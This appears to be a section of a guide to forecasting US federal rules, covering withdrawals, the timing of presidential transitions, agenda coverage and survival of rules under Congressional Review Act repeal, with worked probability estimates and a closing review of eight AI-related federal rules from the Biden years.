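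### Four ways a rulemaking can end without a rule

An agency that gives up on a rule can record a withdrawal, move the entry to the long-term section, put it on the inactive list or leave it out of the next edition. Only a withdrawal clearly ends the rulemaking, and the public may learn of it late. An agency can usually withdraw a proposal for any reason and without taking comments, according to *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2008). It may not publish a separate notice, because a withdrawal imposes no new duty on anyone. OSHA proposed limits on workers' exposure to tuberculosis in 1997 and first announced in the December 2003 agenda that it had dropped them.

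An agency that moves a rule to the agenda's long-term section may be delaying it or may have quietly dropped it. The size of that section also depends on White House instructions, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Analysis of “The Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda of Federal Regulations”* (2021) quotes. In 2012 OIRA asked agencies to "consider terminating the listing" of entries with no likely activity, and in 2013 it told them to remove such entries. The agenda shrank by 19 percent between the year-end editions of 2012 and 2013, from 4,062 entries to 3,305. In 2017 OIRA saw merit in listing long-term rules again, and their number rose from 558 to 762. An entry's disappearance in 2013 is therefore weak evidence that the agency had just abandoned the rule.

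Copeland found a rule on egg products that stayed on the agenda for 26 editions, or about 13 years, before dropping off. But by 2021 the Competitive Enterprise Institute was listing an Agriculture Department rule on the inspection of eggs and egg products among the initiatives in recent editions. If this was the same rule, a researcher who had recorded its disappearance as a failure would have been wrong.

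People writing forecasting questions should specify which of these endings counts. "Will the agency withdraw the rule by June?" can resolve as "no" even if nobody has worked on the rule for years.

### Why 17 percent is not the withdrawal rate

O’Connell built a database from every edition of the agenda between 1983 and 2003, combining repeated entries so that each RIN counts once.

| What the entry records | Rulemakings |
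|---|---|
| All rulemakings | 39,537 |
| At least one proposal | 20,253 |
| At least one final action | 23,973 |
| At least one interim final rule | 2,804 |
| At least one direct final rule | 236 |
| At least one withdrawal or deletion | 6,725 |

Dividing 6,725 by 39,537 gives 17 percent, but this isn't the chance that an agency will abandon a listed rule, because some of the 6,725 were not failures. The count includes entries marked "deleted at agency request", and an agency may delete an entry because it has merged the rule with another or replaced it, as the EPA often did in Groseclose's study. A few of the withdrawals also came after the agency had issued an interim or direct final rule.

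Many other rulemakings ended with no recorded outcome, or had not ended yet:

> no recorded rule of any kind = 39,537 − (23,973 + 2,804 + 236) = 12,524, or 32 percent
>
> neither a rule nor a withdrawal = 12,524 − 6,725 = 5,799, or 15 percent

Both figures are minimums, because one rulemaking can appear in several rows of the table. Some of the 5,799 were still under way in 2003, and some had probably vanished. Others may have finished under a label that the database doesn't count, since agencies coded about 10 percent of their actions as "Other". Agencies also occasionally changed a rule's RIN, which made one rulemaking look like two.

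Some errors therefore raise the 17 percent figure and others lower it. The figure also sets no time limit for reaching an outcome, and it combines rules listed in 1983, which had twenty years to reach one, with rules listed in 2003. A better estimate would need a cohort like Copeland's, but spanning a change of president.

### The rhythm of a presidency

O’Connell also tested how rulemaking changes over a presidency, using yearly counts for ten of the busiest agencies from 1983 to 2002. The published results are coefficients from a statistical model of counts, which convert to percentages as follows:

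> change in proposals in a president's first year = e^(−0.294) − 1 ≈ −25 percent

| Period | What the agencies did | Estimated change | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's first year | Issued proposals | −25% | −43% to −3% |
| First year after a change of party in Congress | Issued proposals | −16% | −24% to −7% |
| President's last November to January | Completed rules | +42% | +18% to +72% |
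| President's first year | Withdrew rules | +15% | −39% to +116% |
| First year after a change of party in Congress | Withdrew rules | +97% | 0% to +285% |

Rulemaking starts slowly under a new president, who has to choose agency heads, get them confirmed by the Senate and give them time to learn the job. Many new presidents also begin with a freeze on new rules. In 2001, agencies issued a total of 124 significant proposals, compared with 176 the year before and 194 the year after. Interim final rules, however, rose in 1989, 1993 and 2001, all first years of a presidency, perhaps because new officials want results sooner than a proposal and comment period would allow. Some of the 2001 rules were probably responses to the September 11 attacks.

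The pattern is weaker for the largest final rules. By 31 May of their first year, agencies had published 22 economically significant rules under Biden, 18 under Clinton, 14 under George W. Bush, 11 under Obama and 4 under Trump, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Biden Administration’s First Unified Agenda* (2021). A pandemic or a new law can evidently outweigh the usual slow start. The pace was slow again in 2025. According to the center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats*, the first noticeable rise came in July, when agencies issued four economically significant rules.

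Withdrawals roughly doubled after party control of Congress changed, but a new president had no clear effect. These results are the most surprising and the least certain. Most of the evidence on Congress comes from one event, the Republican victory of 1994, and the Internal Revenue Service accounted for most of the withdrawals by non-cabinet agencies in 1995. The effect of Congress is also not statistically significant in a slightly different version of the model. The data include only three new presidents, one from the same party as his predecessor. Cabinet departments did withdraw unusually many rules in 2001 and 2002, after the White House changed parties.

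Gersen and O'Connell tracked individual rules instead of yearly totals. When party control of the White House or Congress changed after a rule was proposed, agencies took longer to finish the rules they kept and withdrew the others sooner. A forecaster should therefore lower the estimated chance of early publication after such a change, even for a rule the new officials seem willing to keep.

### What new presidents did with the old agenda

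Since 2017, new presidents have withdrawn more rules than O'Connell's data would suggest. The table gives the withdrawals in each president's first agenda. The figures up to 2021 come from the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

| First agenda of | Withdrawals | Share of completed actions |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 181 | 21% |
| Obama | 156 | 23% |
| Trump, first term | 469 | 43% |
| Biden | 272 | 35% |
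| Trump, second term | 402 | 44% |

The last row combines two sources. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's Spring 2025 Unified Agenda* (2025) counts 910 completed actions. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Trump Regulatory Agenda Swings the Pendulum Against Crucial Protections* found 402 withdrawals by matching the RINs in Biden's last agenda, from Fall 2024, with those in the new edition. The 402 may omit a few withdrawals, because 110 of the 910 completed actions had never appeared in an agenda before. The count also covers almost nine months, longer than the usual gap between editions, so the second Trump administration had more time to withdraw rules than Biden had.

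Withdrawals also make up a larger share of completed actions when agencies finish fewer rules, so a better denominator is the list of unfinished rules that the new president inherited. The Fall 2024 agenda had 2,233 active and 645 long-term entries, so the 402 withdrawals were about 14 percent of the total. The Fall 2020 agenda had 2,636 active and 586 long-term entries, and Biden's 272 withdrawals were about 8 percent of those.

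Delays are easy to confuse with withdrawals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute reports that the first Trump administration withdrew or delayed 1,579 planned actions early on. The administration's first agenda listed only 469 withdrawals, so most of the 1,579 were probably delays, though later editions would have added some withdrawals. Treating all 1,579 as withdrawals would greatly overestimate how many rules agencies had formally ended.

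The second Trump administration also chose to shelve many rules. The Center for Progressive Reform found that agencies had moved 222 entries from the proposed rule stage and 113 from the final rule stage to the long-term section. Another 239 had become inactive, including 49 that had been at the final stage. These counts, together with the size of the new active list, roughly show what became of the 2,233 previously active entries.

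| Status in September 2025 | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still active | At most 1,234 | 55% |
| Long-term | 335 | 15% |
| Inactive | 160 | 7% |
| Everything else, mostly finished or withdrawn | At least 504 | 23% |

The top row is the new edition's 2,099 active entries minus the 865 that appeared for the first time. It is a maximum because some of the remaining entries came from the long-term section or from older editions. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors strong regulation, writes that relatively few of the old rules stayed in place or moved forward. The totals here suggest more continuity, probably because routine rules continue under any president.

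An entry can also stay on the agenda while the content of the rule changes. The cyber incident rule (CIRCIA), for example, kept its RIN through the handover while CISA was apparently still deciding its scope. Forecasters predicting a particular requirement, rather than any rule with that RIN, should reread the abstract after a handover.

The new entries show the change of direction more clearly than the old ones. The Center for Progressive Reform counted 868 new active entries in the Spring 2025 edition (the GW Regulatory Studies Center counted 865), and more than half of them were deregulatory. New entries made up 41 percent of the active list, compared with 24 percent in Biden's first agenda and 33 percent in Trump's first term.

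Controversial rules are the most at risk. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration asked for information about menthol in cigarettes, and a ban was in Biden's first agenda in 2021. The Spring 2025 agenda lists the ban as withdrawn, along with limits on nicotine in cigarettes and a ban on flavored cigars. A forecaster in 2021 would have seen a high-priority rule that the health secretary publicly supported, but four years later there was still no final rule.

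A new president's first executive orders often indicate which agenda entries will be dropped. Biden revoked a Trump order on immigration, and the Department of Homeland Security then withdrew several proposals, including one to collect more biometric data. An entry on a subject covered by such an order needs a new forecast immediately, rather than when the next agenda comes out, which in 2025 was not until September.

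### The rush before a handover

Outgoing officials try to finish their rules because their successors can easily drop unfinished ones. GAO compared the number of economically significant final rules that executive agencies published in each president's final months, from 23 September to 20 January, with the number published in the same months of the three previous years.

| President | Average in the three earlier years | Last period | Ratio |
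|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 16 | 45 | 2.8 |
| George W. Bush | 19 | 56 | 3.0 |
| Obama | 27 | 55 | 2.1 |
| Trump, first term | 21 | 67 | 3.1 |

GAO summarizes the first three ratios as roughly 2.5. Leaving out 11 rules on the COVID-19 pandemic lowers Trump's last count to 56 and the ratio to 2.6. The last-period counts are then 45, 56, 55 and 56, which vary less than the ratios. Starting from about 55 would therefore be a better way to forecast the number of large rules at the end of a term than multiplying the previous year's count by 2.5.

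The rush seems to involve mainly large rules. O'Connell estimated a 42 percent increase for rules of all sizes, far less than the doubling or tripling GAO found, although the two studies cover different agencies and years. O'Connell also found that independent agencies generally did not speed up at the end of a presidency.

For a single major rule at the final stage, the constant monthly chance of publication was 4.3 percent. If the rush multiplies that by 2.5, it becomes about 10.8 percent:

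> ordinary four months = 1 − (1 − 0.043)^4 ≈ 16 percent
>
> last four months of a presidency = 1 − (1 − 0.108)^4 ≈ 37 percent

This is a rough adjustment, because GAO's counts also include rules that were never on the agenda. The chance should be higher for a rule that already has a proposal and a closed comment period. Under Clinton, Bush and Obama, between 78 and 82 percent of the late rules followed a proposal, a larger share than in ordinary years. In Trump's first term the share was smaller, at 64 percent compared with 77 percent in ordinary years.

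The election result can matter too, because a president who expects another term has less reason to hurry before the election. Trump's agencies published 12 of their 67 late rules before Election Day in 2020 and 55 after it, and their weekly rate rose from two to five. The rate also rose after the 2000 and 2016 elections, but it fell slightly after the 2008 election.

Only the next administration can finish most rules proposed late in a presidency. George H. W. Bush's agencies issued the most late proposals in O'Connell's data. The agency figures add up to 303 between the 1992 election and the inauguration, compared with 203 at the end of Clinton's presidency. A new administration can also drop proposals from earlier in the election year. In August 1992 the Transportation Department proposed looser limits on truck drivers' hours and received 67,922 comments and petition signatures. The Clinton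 administration scrapped the plan two weeks after taking office.

Agencies rushed to issue rules twice in 2024. In the spring, they tried to finish rules early enough that Congress could not easily repeal them, and issued around 61 economically significant rules in April and May, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The center's *2024 Regulatory Year in Review* found no comparable surge so early in the year under the three previous presidents, and attributes the change to the unusually large number of Obama-era rules that Congress repealed in 2017. A second, more traditional rush followed the November election. If future presidents copy this schedule, forecasters will have to raise their estimates of the chance of publication in the spring of an election year as well as at its end.

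### Scoring the Fall 2024 agenda

The Fall 2024 agenda came out on 13 December, five weeks before Biden left office. It listed 53 high-impact actions (those above the $200 million threshold then in effect) that agencies planned for December and January, 18 of them proposals and 35 final rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center warned that many of these plans might signal the administration's priorities more than what agencies could realistically finish.

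Zoey Xie of the center later checked the 53 against the Federal Register. In the Federal News Network radio interview *How much of Biden's regulatory agenda will survive under Trump?*, Xie said agencies had completed 25 of them, or 47 percent. The count was still running, so the final number may be higher.

The score flatters the agenda a little, because some of the 53 were hardly forecasts. The Labor Department had published a rule on seasonal work visas on 2 December and a proposal on wages for disabled workers on 4 December, both before the agenda appeared. The Department of Homeland Security published its work permit rule on the day the agenda came out. Three veterans' proposals were also out by 18 December. Leaving out all six gives:

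> (25 − 6) ÷ (53 − 6) = 19 ÷ 47 ≈ 40 percent

Either way, if the running count was close to final, agencies missed at least as many of their short-range dates as they met, even though they were working unusually fast. They normally issue fewer than five actions of this size a month, so 25 in two months is more than two and a half times the usual pace. A near date in a president's last agenda therefore has roughly an even chance of being met, much higher than the 8 percent that the constant-chance formula gives for two months.

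A new president can delay even a rule that a department evidently still wants. The Labor Department had planned to finish one of the missing rules, on the automatic transfer of retirement accounts, by January 2025. It kept the rule under the new president but also missed the new date of September 2026.

There appears to be no published count of how many of the 25 completed actions the new administration or Congress later suspended or repealed. The Spring 2025 agenda can't provide one, because listing a rule as withdrawn doesn't prove that the agency never published it. For example, the GW Regulatory Studies Center found Energy Department rules on water heaters and commercial refrigerators among the agenda's withdrawals, but the department had planned final rules for water heaters and other products in the last weeks of Biden's term. A proper count would require following each RIN through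 the Federal Register and checking for resolutions of Congress, postponed effective dates, court rulings and later repeals.

### Forecasting survival separately

The Bush administration kept the energy standards for washing machines that were issued late in Clinton's presidency. In 2001, Congress repealed another set of late Clinton rules, on repetitive strain and similar workplace injuries, in the first successful use of the Congressional Review Act. A forecast that both sets of rules would be published would have been correct, but a company that used it to plan the next five years would have wrongly expected the injury rules to stay in force.

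The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast way to cancel a rule. Both chambers must pass a resolution of disapproval, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The agency then can't issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorizes it. A lookback period lets a new Congress repeal rules issued in the final months of the previous one. According to Public Citizen's *Congressional Review Act Targets in the 119th Congress*, the Congressional Research Service expected this period to cover rules issued from 1 August 2024. Repeal is most likely when one party wins the White House and both chambers, because an outgoing president's party would rarely vote to repeal that president's rules, and a president would normally veto a repeal of their own.

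Congress used the act to repeal 16 rules in 2017, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *2024 Regulation roundup*. Obama's agencies had published 55 economically significant rules in their last four months, all within the lookback period. Even if all 16 repealed rules had been among those 55, Congress would have repealed only 29 percent of them. The true share was probably much lower, because Congress could also repeal smaller rules and ones published earlier in the lookback period. Congress therefore did not repeal most of the large late rules, even though it set a record for repeals that year.

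A new president can also freeze pending rules. Hours after George W. Bush's inauguration in 2001, the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, sent agencies a memo telling them to send no rule for publication without approval from a Bush appointee. Agencies also had to withdraw rules that the Federal Register had not yet published and postpone the effective dates of published rules that were not yet in force. The memo exempted emergency rules and rules with statutory or court deadlines, and it only asked independent agencies to comply. A court deadline therefore helps protect a rule from a freeze, in addition to making it more likely to arrive on time.

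A major rule usually cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, so the agency has to publish it by about 21 November for it to be in force on 20 January. The stages below apply if the White House changes party and Congress is willing to repeal the rule.

| Date of publication | Fast repeal by Congress | Freeze by the new president |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lookback period, which began around August in 2024 | No | Usually too late |
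| From then until about 21 November | Possible | Usually too late |
| From about 21 November to 20 January | Possible | Possible until the rule takes effect |
| Not published by 20 January | Not needed | Likely |

The Federal Register displays documents for public inspection before it formally publishes them, and new presidents used to withdraw rules at that stage. In July 2022, a federal appeals court held that the Agriculture Department had broken the law by withdrawing such a rule without notice and comment. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Quantifying the Effects of Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture* (2022) found that the last two incoming presidents had withdrawn relatively few documents at that stage, though some were significant rules. Forecasters should now check the public inspection page on a president's last day, because a rule that has reached it is harder to withdraw.

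A rule that survives both Congress and the freeze is safer, but an agency can still repeal it. The repeal normally needs its own full rulemaking and may arrive late. The Trump administration tried to shorten this process. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), OIRA promised in an October 2025 memo to review deregulatory actions within 28 days, or 14 days for the repeal of "facially unlawful" rules, and encouraged agencies to skip public comment on the latter. These deadlines are not a reliable guide to timing, since the repeal of carbon standards for power plants, for example, spent at least 117 days under review.

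Courts can strike down a rule or block attempts to delay it. In 2018 a court struck down the Labor Department's 2016 rule on the duties of financial advisers, which Trump had earlier ordered delayed. Another court threw out the Trump administration's repeated delays to an Obama-era rule on debt relief for defrauded students. Congress can also leave a rule in place but remove the penalty for breaking it. In 2025 it cut the maximum civil penalty for missing federal fuel economy standards to zero, while the repeal of the Biden-era standards was still only a proposal. The standards were therefore still in effect, but carmakers faced no fines for missing them.

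The two forecasts combine by multiplication:

> chance that a rule is in force on a given day = chance of publication in time × chance that a published rule survives until then

The Fall 2024 score suggests that a high-impact rule due in the last two months of a presidency has about a 47 percent chance of being published. The 2017 figures suggest that at least 71 percent of published rules would escape repeal by Congress. Using that minimum, the chance of both is 0.47 × 0.71, or about 33 percent. This estimate leaves out freezes, court rulings and repeal by the agency, any of which would lower it. The publication figure also includes proposals as well as final rules.

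As a handover approaches, a rule becomes more likely to be published but less likely to survive. The average survival rate overstates the chances of the most controversial rules, because an outgoing administration has the strongest reason to hurry the rules its successor most wants to remove. A forecaster can nearly ignore the chance of survival for a routine payment update, but for a contested rule published in December, it may matter more than the chance of publication.

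## Rules that arrive without having been listed

Between 1983 and 2014, federal agencies published about 72 percent of their proposed rules without first listing them in the Unified Agenda. Among the largest final rules, the unlisted share has ranged from 5 to 31 percent. These figures differ mostly because the studies count different rules, and partly because they differ on what qualifies as a listing. The figure a forecaster uses affects whether a missing agenda entry is strong or weak evidence that no rule is coming.

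### Coverage from 28 to 95 percent

| Source | Rules counted | What counts as a listing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nou and Stiglitz | 65,833 proposals, 1983–2014 | Any entry before publication | 28% |
| Nou and Stiglitz | Significant proposals, from the mid-1990s | Entry at the proposed rule stage or earlier | About 70% |
| Nou and Stiglitz | Economically significant proposals, same years | Entry at the proposed rule stage or earlier | About 75% |
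| Copeland | 231 significant proposals, 2008 | Any earlier entry | About 75% |
| Copeland | 88 significant proposals, executive agencies, early 2014 | Proposed rule stage in the previous edition | 94% |
| Copeland | 22 proposals, independent agencies, early 2014 | Any earlier entry | 32% |
| Copeland | 55 significant final rules, executive agencies, early 2014 | Final rule stage in the previous edition | About 75% |
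| Copeland | 20 final rules, independent agencies, early 2014 | Final rule stage in the previous edition | 35% |
| GAO | 658 economically significant final rules, 1996–2021 | Any entry in the previous spring's edition | 69–95% |

The lowest figure covers every proposal in the Federal Register, and most of those are narrow. About 9,000 are airworthiness directives, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) orders the correction of an unsafe condition in an aviation product. Leaving them out would raise coverage to at most 32 percent, even if the FAA had listed none of them. Other agencies issue narrow rules too. Nou and Stiglitz read a random sample of 200 proposals from after 1994, and 113 came from the FAA, the EPA and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Only about 10 of the 113 had an earlier agenda entry. If coverage in the whole sample was the usual 28 percent, about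 46 of the other 87 proposals (53 percent) had an earlier entry.

The 28 percent is a generous estimate. Only 11,345 proposals, or 17 percent, had a confirmed earlier entry. The estimate also includes 6,958 agenda entries that couldn't be matched to any proposal, on the assumption that agencies had listed and later proposed all of them. About 8,500 other proposals had a matching entry that appeared only after the proposal was published. Finding a rule's RIN in the agenda therefore doesn't show that the agency announced the rule in advance. A researcher has to check whether the first edition that includes it came out before the proposal.

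Coverage is much higher for rules important enough for White House review. Copeland's measure of it rose from about 75 percent in 2008 to 94 percent in early 2014, even though the 2014 test was stricter. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Either agencies became more careful or coverage varies a lot from year to year, so the 94 percent is better treated as a good result than as typical.

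GAO has the longest record for large final rules. For its 2023 audit, GAO checked whether the previous spring's agenda listed each rule that executive agencies published between 23 September and 20 January.

| President | Ordinary years | Last months in office |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 79% (56 of 71) | 71% (32 of 45) |
| George W. Bush | 69% (94 of 136) | 88% (49 of 56) |
| Obama | 82% (135 of 164) | 95% (52 of 55) |
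| Trump, first term | 88% (56 of 64) | 87% (58 of 67) |
| All four | 78% (341 of 435) | 86% (191 of 223) |

The large rules that agencies rush out before a presidential handover are, if anything, less likely than other large rules to arrive unlisted. Clinton's last months look like an exception because two departments left four yearly rules on Medicare and migratory bird hunting out of the spring 2000 edition of the agenda. Anyone who knew the yearly cycle could have predicted those four rules without the agenda, and listing them would have raised coverage to 80 percent. At the end of Trump's first term, about five of the nine unlisted rules responded to the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the spring 2020 edition came out on 30 June, five months after the health secretary declared an emergency.

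The Spring 2025 edition allows a rough update. Its completed actions include 508 finished rules, after excluding 402 withdrawals. Of all the completed actions, 110 had never appeared in an earlier edition. If none of those 110 were withdrawals, agencies had previously listed 398 of the 508 rules, or 78 percent. The share of all rules listed must be lower, because many narrow rules never appear in the agenda.

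### Early arrivals from the long-term section

Some rules are in the agenda but at the wrong stage. An agency may put a rule in the long-term section and then publish it within the year. GAO's test counts such a rule as listed, but Copeland's test for final rules doesn't, because it requires an entry at the final rule stage.

This may be why coverage in Obama's ordinary years was 82 percent in GAO's audit but about 75 percent in Copeland's count for early 2014. However, Copeland counted only 55 rules, so the difference could be due to chance, and the two studies cover different sets of rules. The comparison suggests that early arrivals are a modest problem for executive agencies.

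Long-term entries are a bigger problem at the FCC than at other agencies, because the FCC tends to put nearly everything it lists in the long-term section. A long-term FCC entry is poor evidence that the commission will wait a year before acting, so a forecaster should search every section for the subject of the rule.

A wider search will still miss some proposals. In Copeland's count, only 7 of the 22 proposals from independent agencies had an earlier entry at any stage. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 16 to 53 percent, but even the top of that range is far below the rate for executive agencies.

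Nou and Stiglitz found a much smaller gap, with independent agencies only about five percentage points behind. Their figure covers all proposals, and the thousands of unlisted FAA and EPA rules pull down the average for executive agencies. Coverage of all proposals ranged from under 10 percent at about ten agencies, including the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security, to over 70 percent at the housing department and the Railroad Retirement Board. These differences reflect both the agencies' habits and how many narrow rules they issue.

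### Do agencies hide rules from Congress?

Members of Congress have accused agencies of leaving rules off their agendas on purpose. During George W. Bush's presidency, for example, Democratic legislators called it "highly unusual" that OSHA had not listed a planned rule on risk assessments.

Agencies have a motive to leave a rule off the agenda, because listing it early gives opponents more time to organize while the text is still easy to change. Before a proposal is published, a congressional committee or a trade group may be able to change it with a phone call or a meeting. After publication, courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that interested people could reasonably have foreseen it. The agency can then argue that it is too late for major changes.

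Nou and Stiglitz reasoned that agencies hiding rules for this purpose would do it most when Congress was hostile, so they compared periods when the president's party controlled both chambers with periods when the other party held at least one. Coverage was about four points lower under divided government. It was about seven points lower for proposals of more than 5,000 words, a cutoff that excludes nearly all airworthiness directives, and about eight points lower for long proposals from executive agencies, whose leaders are usually closest to the president. Independent agencies showed a smaller drop that was not statistically significant.

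The researchers found no sign that agencies hide rules from the president. They estimated how far each agency was likely to disagree with the president of the day, using experts' ratings of how liberal or conservative the agency is. Greater disagreement made essentially no difference to coverage. This makes sense, because a president can learn about a rule without the agenda, from political appointees or through OIRA's review.

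Republicans unexpectedly won control of the House on 8 November 1994, six days before that fall's agenda came out. Coverage had been about 30 percent before the election and fell by about seven percentage points immediately afterwards. It did not fall this way after elections that left control of Congress unchanged. Nou and Stiglitz argue that agencies had time to remove rules the new majority might oppose, because agencies can revise entries until shortly before publication.

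Leaving new rules out of the November edition could stop coverage from rising, but it could hardly push coverage below its earlier level within days, because a rule that had appeared in the April edition still counted as listed. A change in which rules agencies published probably explains at least part of the drop. For instance, agencies may have delayed some listed rules while continuing to publish routine, unlisted ones. The researchers reasonably reject a related possibility, that agencies wrote new rules to please the new majority, because drafting takes too long. That objection doesn't apply to holding back a finished proposal, which an agency can do immediately.

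The comparison over thirty years is stronger evidence, but agencies still may not have been hiding rules on purpose. A new majority may push agencies toward different rules, and an agenda published twice a year can't keep up with the change. The White House, rather than the agencies, may also be deciding what to leave out, since OIRA reviews the entries. Longer proposals were more likely to appear in the agenda, as were those that affected more than one part of the federal rulebook, so the largest rules were not the ones most often left out.

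Divided government lowers the agenda's coverage by four percentage points, while 72 percent of all proposals are unlisted. Even if that whole drop is deliberate, most omissions must have other causes, such as narrow rules that agencies don't bother to list, poor coordination inside an agency, or events that nobody foresaw.

The Agriculture Department's 2013 rule on country-of-origin labels for meat shows how an important rule can miss the agenda even when the agency isn't trying to hide it. On 12 March, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, the department proposed new labels that would affect more than 7,000 firms. It issued the final rule 73 days later, on 24 May. The Federal Register didn't publish the next agenda until 23 July, so the whole rulemaking took place between two editions.

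### Rules that skip the proposal

An agency can issue a final rule without proposing it if the agency finds "good cause", meaning that taking comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In an August 2026 audit, GAO examined the 1,177 major rules that agencies published between 20 January 2013 and 20 January 2025. It found that 128 of them, or 11 percent, were interim final or direct final rules with no earlier proposal.

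Agencies cited good cause for skipping notice and comment on 82 of the 116 interim final rules. Most of the others relied on a different exemption, such as the one for grants and loans, or on a statute that required the agency to skip it. Eleven of the 12 direct final rules were Energy Department efficiency standards, which have their own statutory procedure.

The pandemic inflated these numbers. Agencies issued 45 of the 128 rules in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared with three to ten a year from 2013 to 2019. Fifty-five of the rules responded to COVID-19, including 30 on a single small-business loan program. Without those 55, the share falls to 73 of 1,122, or 6.5 percent.

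But the audit probably misses some rules, because it covers only those that agencies labeled interim final or direct final. In its 2023 audit, which included final rules of every kind, GAO found no proposal for 192 of the 658 economically significant rules, or 29 percent. The 2023 audit covers earlier years and only four months of each year, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, forecasters can't rule out a large rule arriving soon just because there is no proposal.

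A rule without a proposal may still be in the agenda. Of the same 658 rules, 192 had no proposal and 126 were missing from the previous spring's edition, so at least 66 of the 192, about a third, had an entry in that edition. The agenda may have been the only official warning of these rules.

Forecasters can also overestimate how often agencies follow an interim final rule with a final one. Agencies had done so for only 52 of the 116, or 45 percent. Some of the rest were recent and may still get a final rule, but the starting estimate that an agency will "finalize" an interim rule should be below 50 percent.

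In April 2025, a presidential memorandum directed agencies to repeal certain rules without first proposing the repeal, where the good cause exception allows it. OIRA's memo on quick reviews of repeals followed six months later. GAO's count ends before either document was issued, and GAO concludes that their longer-term effect is not yet known.

The older figures are a weak guide to these repeals because they include few similar cases. Agencies cited "contrary to the public interest" for 75 of the 82 good cause rules and "impracticable" for 53, often giving both reasons. According to GAO's earlier work, agencies generally use these for emergencies and tight deadlines. They cited "unnecessary" for only 13 rules, but that is probably the natural reason to give when repealing a rule the administration considers plainly unlawful, since comments would not change the result. A forecaster should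 allow for a repeal that arrives without a proposal, but shouldn't assume that a listed repeal will skip the proposal unless its timetable shows a final rule as the next step.

### What a missing entry is worth

The value of a missing entry depends on how often rules of that kind appear in the agenda beforehand. If agencies list nearly all such rules, a missing entry is strong evidence that none is coming soon. A rough calculation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

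> odds after finding no entry ≈ odds before × (1 − coverage)

Suppose a forecaster gives a rule a 30 percent chance of being issued in the next several months, based on news reports. The odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. If coverage is 81 percent, the average in GAO's 2023 audit, a missing entry lowers the odds to 0.43 × 0.19, or about 0.08, a chance of about 8 percent.

| Type of rule | Coverage | Chance after finding no entry, starting from 30% |
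|---|---|---|
| Significant proposal, executive agency | 70–94% | 3–11% |
| Economically significant final rule, executive agency | 81% | 8% |
| Significant final rule, independent agency | 35% | 22% |
| Significant proposal, independent agency | 32% | 23% |
| Any proposal, all agencies | 28% | 24% |

The formula slightly overstates the effect because it assumes that agencies never list rules that don't arrive, when they often do. The figure for final rules at independent agencies is also less certain than it looks, since Copeland counted only entries at the final rule stage. If a search of every section finds nothing, the true chance may be lower than 22 percent.

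When a major rule from an executive department is missing from the agenda, a forecaster should sharply lower the estimated chance that it will arrive, but a missing entry should hardly change the forecast for an FCC rule or an airworthiness directive. Under divided government, a forecaster can lower the coverage figure by a few points, but the type of agency and rule matters far more.

The 2025 order against issuing unlisted rules should make a missing entry stronger evidence that no rule is coming, despite the order's exceptions. But the agenda now comes out less often, which weakens that evidence by giving agencies more time to start and finish a rule between editions. OIRA has also typically asked for entries three to six months before the agenda is published, so an entry may be missing because the law, court ruling or emergency behind the rule came after the agency had filled in its forms.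 In that case, the missing entry is very weak evidence that no rule is coming.

A missing agenda entry also matters little once other evidence shows that the agency has written the rule. If OIRA is already reviewing an unlisted rule, the forecast should start from how long reviews usually take and how they usually end.

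## How AI-related rules and promises have turned out

Federal agencies issued four of eight prominent AI-related rules that they proposed or announced between 2022 and 2024. They withdrew one and have not finalized the other three. All four issued rules came out before President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

The Unified Agenda has no category for AI, so anyone listing AI-related rules has to choose which ones count. This list includes rules on AI models themselves and rules on cars, investments and medical software that are only partly about AI.

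### Eight rules from the Biden years

| Rule | Agency | Proposed | Outcome | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about algorithms in medical records software (HTI-1) | Health department | April 2023 | Issued January 2024 | 9 months |
| Quality standards for automated home valuations | Six financial regulators | June 2023 | Issued August 2024 | 14 months |
| Limits on US investment in Chinese AI and other technologies | Treasury | July 2024 | Issued November 2024 | 4 months |
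| Ban on certain connected cars with links to China or Russia | Commerce | September 2024 | Issued January 2025 | 4 months |
| Conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software | SEC | July 2023 | Withdrawn June 2025 | 23 months |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Commerce | January 2024 | No final rule | – |
| Reports from developers of large AI models | Commerce | September 2024 | No final rule | – |
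| Commercial surveillance and data security | FTC | Advance notice only, August 2022 | No proposal | – |

HTI-1 came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the health department that certifies electronic health records. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96 percent of hospitals. If that software offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, it had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performed.

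ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* gives 11 March 2024 as its effective date, but the AI duty did not apply until January 2025. A forecasting question about the effective date therefore had a different answer from one about when hospitals would get the information.

The Treasury rule carries out an executive order of 9 August 2023 on investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern". The Department of the Treasury published the final text, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), on 15 November 2024, 133 days after proposing it and 464 days after the order. Counting from the proposal instead of the order therefore makes the process look more than three times as fast.

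### Comparing them with other rules

Agencies had proposed seven of the eight rules, and they finished four of those seven (57 percent) within 16 months of the proposal. In Copeland's cohort, 51 percent of major final rules arrived within 16 months of an agenda's publication. The different starting points make the two figures hard to compare, and seven cases are too few to establish a rate. The 95 percent interval runs from about 25 to 84 percent, so AI rules could be much more or much less likely to arrive than other rules.

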